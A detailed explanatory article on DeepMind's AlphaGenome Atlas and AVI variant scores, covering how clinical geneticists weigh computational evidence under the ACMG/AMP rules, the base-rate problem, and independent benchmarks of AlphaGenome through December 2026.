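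One of the scientists Mackenzie interviewed, Greg Findlay, said the Atlas "looks like a great resource." Findlay is a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute in London and had no part in the Atlas. He is well placed to comment because he helped develop saturation genome editing, the method used in the ten laboratory screens on which DeepMind tested the AVI score. But he was giving a first impression of the Atlas's usefulness, not assessing its accuracy. Lehner and Kircher had also expected the Atlas to be useful, but warned Nature's readers not to rely on it alone in the clinic.

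Mackenzie described the model less carefully, writing that it predicts how DNA changes alter "proteins, cells and, ultimately, the human experience", although AlphaGenome predicts only how those changes affect molecular activity.

Every prediction program is sometimes wrong, and so are laboratory tests. Doctors and patients need to know how much a prediction should count towards a diagnosis. Clinical geneticists have had written rules on this since 2015.

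### How geneticists weigh evidence about a variant

The rules come from two American professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). They have become the global standard for rare diseases, according to *Recommendations for clinical interpretation of variants found in non-coding regions* (2022). ACGS (2024), from Britain's association of clinical genomic scientists, sets out how British laboratories should apply them.

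A laboratory uses the rules to place each variant in one of five classes, which ACMG (2026) lists as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. There are 28 criteria, covering several kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Points towards disease | Points away from disease |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The variant is absent from large databases, or very rare | It is too common to cause the disease |
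| Family | Affected relatives carry it, or it is new in a child whose parents lack it | Affected relatives do not carry it |
| Laboratory | A reliable experiment shows a harmful effect | A reliable experiment shows no harmful effect |
| Computational | Programs predict a harmful effect | Programs predict no effect |

Each piece of evidence also has a strength. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification* (Laner, 2026) describes a points version of the system, in which supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate evidence 2, strong 4 and very strong 8. Evidence against disease earns negative points. A total of 10 or more classifies a variant as pathogenic, 6 to 9 as likely pathogenic, and 0 to 5 as uncertain.

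The points are a simple way of doing a probability calculation. A variant starts with a 10% chance of being pathogenic, which is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.08:

odds that the variant is pathogenic = (1 ÷ 9) × 2.08^points

Six points give a probability of about 90%, and ten give more than 99%.

Suppose a child has a disease that occurs when a certain gene is not active enough, and a laboratory finds a variant in the non-coding DNA beside that gene. The evidence might build up like this:

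| Evidence added | Points | Total | Probability that the variant is pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| The variant is absent from population databases | +1 | 1 | 19% |
| A program predicts lower expression of the gene | +1 | 2 | 32% |
| Affected relatives also carry the variant | +1 | 3 | 50% |
| A strong experiment shows lower expression | +4 | 7 | 95% |

After the prediction, the variant is still well inside the uncertain class. The experiment makes it likely pathogenic, and would have done so without the prediction, because the total would still have been 6. If an equally strong experiment had shown no effect, the total would have been −1 and the probability about 5%. The prediction may be most useful before the experiment, as a reason for the laboratory to do it.

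Laboratories do not always add up the evidence correctly. Laner, who works at a medical genetics centre in Munich, showed a variant that someone had called likely pathogenic on evidence worth 2 points at best. He advises geneticists never to adopt a classification uncritically from a database, a published paper, a conference talk (including his own) or AI software. He says they should look for the underlying evidence and classify the variant themselves.

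He also separates classifying a variant from diagnosing a patient. The points give the probability that a variant can cause a particular disease, but the ACMG/AMP rules do not cover whether the variant explains a given patient's illness. A patient may carry a pathogenic variant for one disease and be ill with another.

### How much a program's score can count

Joseph Marsh noted in 2023 that physicians' groups recommended counting predictions only as supporting evidence, the weakest level in the ACMG/AMP rules. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* explains that the 2015 version of the rules capped computational evidence at that level and required several lines of it. PP3 and BP4 are the codes for computational evidence for and against a harmful effect.

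The cap has since risen for missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) tested how much evidence the scores of existing programs provide. They found that some programs could provide strong evidence of harm, worth 4 points. ClinGen is an American programme that sets standards for judging genes and variants. Anne O'Donnell-Luria, one of the researchers, later worked on the DNM1 case.

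To calibrate a program in this way, researchers check how it scored variants that laboratories have already classified. Suppose 6% of the pathogenic variants but only 1% of the harmless ones score within a certain narrow range. A score in that range is then six times as likely for a pathogenic variant as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds that a variant is pathogenic by 6. Moderate evidence has to multiply those odds by at least 4.33 and strong evidence by at least 18.7, so this score counts as moderate and earns 2 points.

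Even strong evidence leaves considerable doubt about whether a variant is harmful. It multiplies the odds by 18.7, which raises a starting probability of 10% to about 68%, so nearly a third of variants with this evidence and no other would be harmless.

The programs' results also conflict. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* examined 3,550 variants for which other computational evidence already suggested a link to disease. AlphaMissense rated 80% of them pathogenic, 12% benign and the rest ambiguous. A laboratory that tried several programs and kept the most severe result would therefore find too many harmful variants. It can avoid this by choosing its program before seeing any results. Laner warns that people tend to want to find something, and he recommends assuming that a variant is not pathogenic and then trying to disprove that.

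The same score can also mean different things in different genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (2026) tested separate thresholds for individual genes, using AlphaMissense and two other programs, REVEL and MutPred2. The researchers kept the other evidence about each variant the same, so any change in its class came from the new thresholds. A single point can change the class, because a variant with 4 points from other evidence is uncertain if a supporting prediction brings it to 5 and likely pathogenic if a moderate one brings it to 6.

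#### Converting an AVI score into points

The 2022 thresholds apply to missense programs that existed then, so a laboratory cannot use them for AVI. To turn an AVI score of 30 into points, for example, someone would have to measure how much more often pathogenic variants score 30 than harmless ones do.

Researchers could calibrate AVI as they did the older programs, but they would have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. AVI includes the AlphaMissense score, so a laboratory should not award points for both. DeepMind also trained AVI to tell rare variants from common ones, and the ACMG/AMP rules already give a point for rarity. That overlap is partial, because AVI does not take a variant's own frequency as an input. For now, double counting has little practical effect on patients, because Google DeepMind rules out using Atlas scores in clinical decisions.

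#### The next version of the rules

The professional bodies are preparing a fourth version of the rules, designed from the start around a points system. The third trial phase launched on 14 July 2026, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News*. ClinGen describes the standards as a draft and says its trial calculator is not for clinical use.

Predictions may count for more under the new rules. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* describes an earlier pilot phase, in which Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave clinical laboratories 30 variants to classify, along with the evidence on each. One was a missense variant with only predictive data. The organizers expected it to score 8 points, and all 25 classifications rated it likely pathogenic, though 8% of the participants disagreed with the result they had reached under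 the rules.

One program's score may not have been enough. In the 2015 rules, predictive evidence also includes facts such as whether other changes to the same amino acid cause disease, and the draft may define it just as broadly. The example also concerned a protein change, and geneticists have far more experience predicting the effects of protein changes than of changes in non-coding DNA.

### Why non-coding variants are harder to classify

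Many of the 2015 criteria concern changes to proteins, and until 2022 there was no guidance on adapting them to the rest of the genome. *Recommendations for clinical interpretation of variants found in non-coding regions* supplied it. *Interpretation of molecular autopsy findings in 45 sudden unexplained death cases*, which examined non-coding parts of genes in people who had died without a known cause, summarizes how the criteria carry over:

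| How the criterion applies to non-coding variants | Examples |
|---|---|
| Directly | How common the variant is; whether it is new in the patient; whether affected relatives carry it; how closely the patient's symptoms match the gene |
| With changes | Laboratory experiments; computational predictions; whether the variant disables the gene; whether the patient has a second faulty copy |
| Not at all | Criteria about how well a gene tolerates missense variants |

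Evidence from families and populations applies directly because it does not depend on how the variant works. If six affected relatives carry a variant and six healthy ones do not, that counts as evidence in the same way whether the variant affects an enhancer or a protein.

Laboratory evidence needs more care, because a test of an enhancer variant must use a type of cell in which the enhancer is active, and researchers must know which gene the enhancer controls. In the wrong cells, the variant may show no effect even though it causes disease in another tissue. The Atlas could help researchers choose, because it gives separate predictions for different tissues and nearby genes.

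Computational evidence is also difficult to calibrate, because calibration requires many variants whose effects are already known. *Bioinformatics of germline variant discovery for rare disease diagnostics* (2024) found that non-coding variants were greatly under-represented among those that databases confidently list as pathogenic, and that their share in ClinVar had not grown in five years. The likely reasons, according to the review, are that fewer non-coding variants cause disease and that laboratories often lack the evidence to classify those that do.

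The second reason is self-perpetuating. With few classified variants in non-coding DNA, researchers cannot calibrate a program well for it, so the program's predictions receive few points and more variants stay uncertain. Splicing is a partial exception, because geneticists have studied many variants near the edges of exons. Elsewhere, experiments are the most direct way to classify more variants.

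### One cause among millions of variants

The 10% starting probability in the ACMG/AMP rules suits a variant that a geneticist already has some reason to suspect, not one picked at random from a genome.

Suppose that exactly one of a patient's 4 to 5 million variants causes the disease, and that a score always flags that variant but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Even with this low error rate, the laboratory would get 4,000 to 5,000 false leads along with the true cause. If the patient has 4.5 million variants, the chance that any given flagged variant is the cause is about 1 in 4,500, or 0.02%.

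The error rate is the same for every variant, but there are so many harmless variants that the mistakes vastly outnumber the single success. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Very strong evidence under the ACMG/AMP rules multiplies the odds by 350, which would raise a variant's chance from 1 in 4.5 million to only about 1 in 13,000.

The 0.1% figure is an assumption, not a measurement of AVI. An AVI score of 30 does mark the top 0.1% of all 9 billion possible changes, but most variants that people carry are common and harmless, so fewer than 0.1% of them will probably score that high.

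Laboratories deal with the base-rate problem by reducing the number of variants before they consider a score. With hypothetical but plausible numbers, and the same error rate throughout, the false leads fall quickly:

| Variants considered | Harmless variants | False leads at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4,500,000 | 4,500 |
| Rare ones only | 100,000 | 100 |
| Rare ones near genes that fit the symptoms | 5,000 | 5 |
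| Single-letter changes that neither parent has | 70 | 0.07 |

The last row applies when geneticists have sequenced both parents and suspect a new mutation. It covers the whole genome and does not follow from the row above it.

The real reductions would be smaller for AVI, because it was trained on rarity and so should wrongly flag a larger share of rare variants than of all variants. Each step can also remove the true cause. A laboratory that looks only near known disease genes will miss a gene not yet linked to the disease, and one that looks only for new mutations will miss an inherited cause.

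Patient data show how much it helps to start with fewer variants. After ClinGen allowed missense predictions to count as strong evidence, some geneticists worried that the programs would produce too many such results. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* checked the genomes of 300 people taking part in rare-disease research. The typical participant had one rare missense variant with a strong prediction of harm, and nobody had more than four. These made up about 1% of each person's rare missense variants in disease-associated genes. That rate is ten times the one in the example above, but it produces about one candidate instead of thousands because each person had only about a hundred such variants.

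A healthy person who looks up their own variants is in a much worse position than a patient to interpret the scores. They may have no serious disease to explain, so every alarming score could be a false lead. They also lack the symptoms and family history that would help a doctor dismiss most of these scores.

### Why a ranking still saves work

A score that gives thousands of false leads can still be very useful if a laboratory treats it as a ranking. In the example, a geneticist checking all 4.5 million variants in random order would go through about 2.25 million, on average, before finding the cause. Checking only the flagged variants in random order would take about 2,250 checks. If the geneticist starts with the highest score and the cause ranks 20th, only 19 false leads come before it, and the other 4,481 flagged variants don't need to be checked.

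The work this saves depends on how high the true causes rank. In DeepMind's own test on solved cases, AVI ranked the cause in the top 50 about 30% of the time, so a laboratory that checked the top 50 variants for each patient would check about 170 for each cause it found. That is manageable if each check takes a few minutes on a computer.

Mistakes have worse consequences at later stages. Ruling out a candidate because the gene does not fit the symptoms takes little effort, but testing one in living cells can take months. A wrong diagnosis may lead to the wrong treatment or persuade doctors to stop looking for the real cause. It therefore makes sense to use predictions freely when deciding what to read about, more selectively when deciding what to test, and only as one part of the evidence when classifying a variant.

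Geneticists also risk using the same score twice, first to choose a variant and then to judge whether it is harmful. If they choose a variant because it has the highest score among millions, that score is weaker evidence of harm than it would be for a variant found another way, since some harmless variants among so many will score highly by chance. Evidence that played no part in the choice, such as a family study or an experiment, is a better check.

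A ranking is also safer than a fixed cut-off when the causal variant has a low score, because the variant stays on the list and the laboratory can return to it if the higher-ranked candidates turn out to be harmless.

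## Independent tests and use of the predictions up to December 2026

By early December 2026, no group outside the project appears to have published a test of how high the AVI score ranks the causes of patients' diseases. Several outside groups have tested AlphaGenome itself, some well before the Atlas came out.

Their results apply only partly to the Atlas. The Atlas stores AlphaGenome's predictions, so a test on single-letter changes is also informative about its entries if the testers summarized the predictions in a similar way. The results apply less directly to AVI, because it adds AlphaMissense, conservation and weights learned from variant frequencies.

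Several of the tests used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen variant with an effect scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUROC measures only whether the model finds the variants that have an effect, so a model can score well and still get the direction or size of the effect wrong. A correlation between predicted effects and measured increases and decreases also reflects direction, but it can be perfect even if every predicted effect is ten times too small.

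### Nearly 39,000 variants in human neurons

AlphaGenome did only slightly better than guessing in a large experiment on human neurons. In *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026) took 270-letter pieces of DNA from the regions around more than 500 genes, many of them linked to brain or heart disease. They used a virus to insert each piece into neurons grown from stem cells, then measured how much RNA it produced. They compared the two versions of each piece and found that 1,018 of 38,968 variants (2.6%) detectably changed the amount of RNA.

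The table shows how well several programs picked out those 1,018. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure DeepMind used on ClinVar.

| Program | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.026 |
| CADD | 0.52 | 0.029 |
| Enformer, AlphaGenome's predecessor | 0.57–0.58 | 0.034 |
| AlphaGenome | 0.57–0.58 | 0.034 |
| ChromBPNet, trained on DNA accessibility in these neurons | 0.58 | 0.064 |
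| AlphaGenome, adapted to this experiment | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The researchers are unlikely to have favoured AlphaGenome's rivals. One of them, Martin Kircher, helped create CADD, which came last. DeepMind thanked another, Anshul Kundaje, for feedback on the Atlas.

But the test put AlphaGenome at a disadvantage in other ways. The researchers averaged its predicted changes over all types of experiment and cell, so many weak predictions for other tissues could mask a strong one for neurons. AlphaGenome also predicted each variant's effect in its normal place in the genome, whereas the experiment measured the effect in a short piece of DNA on its own.

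To adapt the model, the researchers kept AlphaGenome's internal representation of DNA and trained a new final stage on part of their data. The large improvement on the rest of the data suggests that the representation already held much of the necessary information, although the new stage may also have learned quirks of the experiment. Atlas users cannot adapt the model in this way using the stored scores.

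The unadapted model did better on variants in the most active pieces of DNA, with an AUROC of about 0.72. The scores did not distinguish increases in activity from decreases, so the test did not assess whether the model predicted the direction of an effect. It also did not compare the sizes of predicted and measured effects.

The neuron experiment also gives a reason not to read a high AVI score as a sign of a large molecular effect. AVI learned to separate rare variants from more common ones, but the experiment detected an effect in 1.9% of rare variants picked at random and 2.1% of variants with a frequency above 5%. The random sample contained only 3,114 rare variants, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. AVI could still be good at finding harmful variants, because natural selection acts on harm to a person, and many changes in an enhancer's activity may do no harm.

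### Promoters and distant enhancers

*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) reports that AlphaGenome often overestimates the effects of variants near a gene's starting point, and that it greatly underestimates them far away. The preprint compares the spread of the predicted effects on gene expression with the spread measured in older reporter experiments, which tested nearly every single-letter change in 15 promoters and enhancers (20,549 variants). A ratio of 1 between the two spreads would mean that the predictions are typically the right size.

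These are seven of the 15 elements, with the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects within each one:

| Gene | Distance from the gene's start (letters) | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBB | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| TERT | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| LDLR | 79 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| IRF6 | 9,947 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| TCF7L2 | 48,297 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| SORT1 | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
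| MYC | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Some of this pattern probably comes from the experiments. A reporter experiment places an enhancer close to a gene, even if the two are normally 123,000 letters apart. In the genome, the same enhancer may share control of the gene with several others, so a change with a large effect in the experiment may have a small one in a person. In that case, even a perfect model of the genome would predict smaller effects than the experiment measured.

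This objection does not explain the rank correlations, because shrinking all the predictions for one enhancer equally would leave their order unchanged. The median correlation is 0.41 for the eight promoters and 0.13 for the seven elements that lie about 10,000 letters or more from their genes. AlphaGenome therefore seems worse both at finding the important letters in distant enhancers and at predicting how much they matter. However, the preprint used the largest predicted change among about 400 tracks, regardless of tissue. This may have hurt the results for enhancers most, since many work in only a few cell types.

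C228T, a well-known cancer mutation in the TERT promoter, had the largest measured effect of 777 variants. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that it raises expression but ranked it 14th. The preprint describes this as a demotion, but a laboratory that tested AlphaGenome's 20 highest-ranked variants would still have found the mutation.

Comparing raw scores between places in the genome is riskier. The preprint reports an AUROC of only about 0.56 when variants from all 15 elements are pooled and ranked by the size of their raw scores. A predicted change of 0.1 may be unremarkable at a promoter but extreme for a distant enhancer, and a single cut-off doesn't account for this difference. Rescaling the scores within each element raised the AUROC to 0.59, but with so few elements the increase could be due to chance.

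The Atlas stores raw scores of this kind, so its users face the same problem. The effect on AVI is less clear, because AVI uses predictions of both RNA and accessibility changes. In the preprint, the spread of predicted RNA changes falls about 25-fold between a promoter and a point 100,000 letters away, while the spread of predicted accessibility changes only halves. The accessibility predictions could therefore partly make up for the weak RNA signal. However, Avsec warned at the launch that AlphaGenome misses some enhancer variants, which suggests that the problem remains.

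*DeepVRegulome* (2025) reports a separate test in which the developers of the DeepVRegulome program compared it with AlphaGenome and other models at predicting variants' effects on 52 transcription factors. AlphaGenome did significantly better with a million letters of DNA as input than with about 16,000. It had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.661 for DeepVRegulome. Its lead shrank to 0.028, and was no longer statistically significant, when the comparison covered only factors with at least 200 positive examples.

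### Splicing deep inside introns

AlphaGenome's best results in independent tests are for splicing. *Benchmarking in silico predictors of deep intronic variant pathogenicity* (Shitik, Zolotikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on variants linked to inherited retinal diseases, which can cause blindness. All the variants were more than 50 DNA letters from the nearest exon, and the pathogenic ones were typically about 1,100 letters away. Such variants can create a false splice site.

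The researchers compared 36 pathogenic variants with 103 harmless ones:

| Program | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | Splicing patterns | 0.917 |
| Pangolin | Splicing patterns | 0.916 |
| AlphaGenome | Splicing predictions | 0.902 |
| CADD | Many kinds of evidence | 0.657 |
| GPN-Star | Comparisons between species | 0.554 |

The differences between the top three could easily be due to chance, so AlphaGenome is about as good as the specialist programs at finding these variants. The comparison only tests how well the programs separate pathogenic variants from harmless ones. It does not show whether the predicted changes in splicing are the right size.

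GPN-Star's poor result is relevant to DeepMind's launch claims because a GPN-Star model came closest to AVI for introns in DeepMind's ClinVar test. GPN-Star identifies positions that evolution has preserved, but a mutation can create a harmful splice site at a position that never mattered before. SpliceAI would be harder to beat on variants deep inside introns.

Laboratory experiments had confirmed ten of the 36 pathogenic variants. The other 26 came from ClinVar, where laboratories may have used programs such as SpliceAI to classify them. That could inflate the scores of all three splicing programs, but the programs ranked in the same order on the ten confirmed variants alone.

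SpliceAI gave three of those ten variants very low scores, although experiments had shown that they disrupt splicing. According to Shitik and colleagues, all the splicing programs missed them, perhaps because these variants damage signals that control splicing instead of creating a new splice site. Without the three, AlphaGenome's AUROC would have been 0.944. A low splicing score is therefore not a good reason to rule out a variant when the symptoms fit the gene.

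The best cut-off for AlphaGenome's combined splicing score was 2.14, which caught 83% of the pathogenic variants and wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless ones. A slightly lower cut-off would have flagged many more harmless variants, because half of them scored above 1.76. The Atlas offers a combined splicing score for every single-letter change, so this test probably applies to it more directly than the others. However, the researchers used only half of AlphaGenome's maximum input. A laboratory would also need to check the cut-off on its own variants.

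The study also measured how many false leads a lower cut-off can add. In 50 patients' genomes, SpliceAI's usual cut-off of 0.2 gave an average of 8 candidates among 214 genes for eye disorders, while a cut-off of 0.05 gave 85. The lower cut-off found 28 of the study's 35 known pathogenic variants, compared with 24 at the usual cut-off.

### Differences between people

AlphaGenome is much better than its predecessor at predicting whose genes are more active, but it still often gets the direction of the difference between people wrong. In *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, Shen (2025) tested the model on 300 genes, using DNA and RNA data from 953 people in the GTEx project. For each person, Shen ran the model on both copies of the DNA around a gene and averaged the two predictions.

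Shen then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured expression across people for each combination of gene and tissue. A positive correlation means that people with higher predicted expression tend to have higher measured expression. AlphaGenome's correlation was positive for 2,459 of 3,430 combinations (72%), compared with 1,557 (45%) for Enformer. For some genes, the two models' correlations had opposite signs. For the gene CUTALP in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and 0.82 with AlphaGenome.

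Simple statistical models that Shen trained on expression data from other people did better overall. AlphaGenome significantly beat one of them, a random forest, in only 63 combinations. The simple models had an advantage because they were trained on data showing how expression of the same gene varies between people, and AlphaGenome was not. But a researcher who already has such data for a gene will usually get better predictions from the simple models. Shen did not test whether the predicted differences were the right size.

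Training on data from individual people does not fully solve the problem. *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* tested AlphaGenome and other models with this kind of training. Predictions for new people improved for genes in the training data, but the models still could not predict how the expression of other genes varied from person to person. They had apparently learned facts about particular genes rather than rules that apply to genes in general.

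These studies gave the models sequences with many variants at once, and the Atlas does not cover such combinations. They are still relevant because a model that predicts the wrong direction for a person's whole sequence is often also wrong about at least one important variant.

DeepMind has already worked on AlphaGenome's difficulty with differences between cell types. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 finds twice as many variants that change gene expression in particular cell types as AlphaGenome does, when 90% of the variants selected are correct. The Atlas still contains the older model's predictions.

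### Problems that users found

In September 2025, a user on AlphaGenome's online forum asked what score should count as evidence that a variant is pathogenic. A member of the AlphaGenome team replied, "We do not have a recommended cutoff," and added that the right calibration might differ between types of variant and prediction. The preprint *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* quotes this exchange and cites other threads. In one, users noticed that predicted effects on RNA tended to be higher for variants to the left of a gene, which the preprint treats as an artefact of the model.

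The preprint also describes an error that anyone with access to the model can check. The C228T mutation is at position 1,295,228 on chromosome 5 in an older version of the reference genome and at 1,295,113 in the current one. In the preprint's test, AlphaGenome scored the old position without a warning, although the reference letter there was different. Papers often give old positions for famous variants, so a careless user could easily score the wrong position. An Atlas search that checks the reference letter would catch many of these mistakes, but it would miss those where both positions happen to have the same letter.

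DeepMind also changed its scoring before the launch, recalibrating the model's percentile scores in June 2026 and fixing a problem with insertions and deletions in July. Researchers who compare older AlphaGenome results with the Atlas therefore need to know when each score was calculated.

### Use of the Atlas since September

Few studies had used the Atlas by early December, three months after its release. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI system for interpreting single-letter variants. Its developers looked up rs6983267, a variant on chromosome 8 near the cancer gene MYC, and reported an AVI score of 0.570, "indicating high predicted regulatory impact."

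A score of 0.570 would mean the opposite on the Atlas's published rank scale, because about 88% of single-letter changes would score at least as high. The figure makes sense only as the raw score, which is hard to interpret without knowing how other variants score. Carl de Boer warned at the launch that people could easily misinterpret AVI.

The misunderstanding could not have affected ARGUS's conclusions, because its developers deliberately kept the AVI score out of the system's decisions. They wanted to know which transcription factors the variant affects, and AVI gives one number for the variant as a whole. The Atlas also has separate predictions for individual factors, and the developers looked up two, RAD21 and SP1. They left out these predictions too, which they noted depended heavily on cell type.

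Other researchers continued to run AlphaGenome themselves. *GIA* (2026), which studies the chemical marks on DNA that scientists use to estimate age, cites the Atlas as a way to compare variants without new experiments. But it scores the variants by running AlphaGenome, using predictions for blood. *Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* ran the model on one mutation and averaged its predictions over kidney tissues and cells to see how RNA and splicing changed along a 5,000-letter stretch of DNA, which a single stored score cannot show.

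None of these studies used AVI to choose unclassified variants and then tested those variants in a laboratory. The Atlas preprint does not appear to have been formally corrected or published in a journal by early December.
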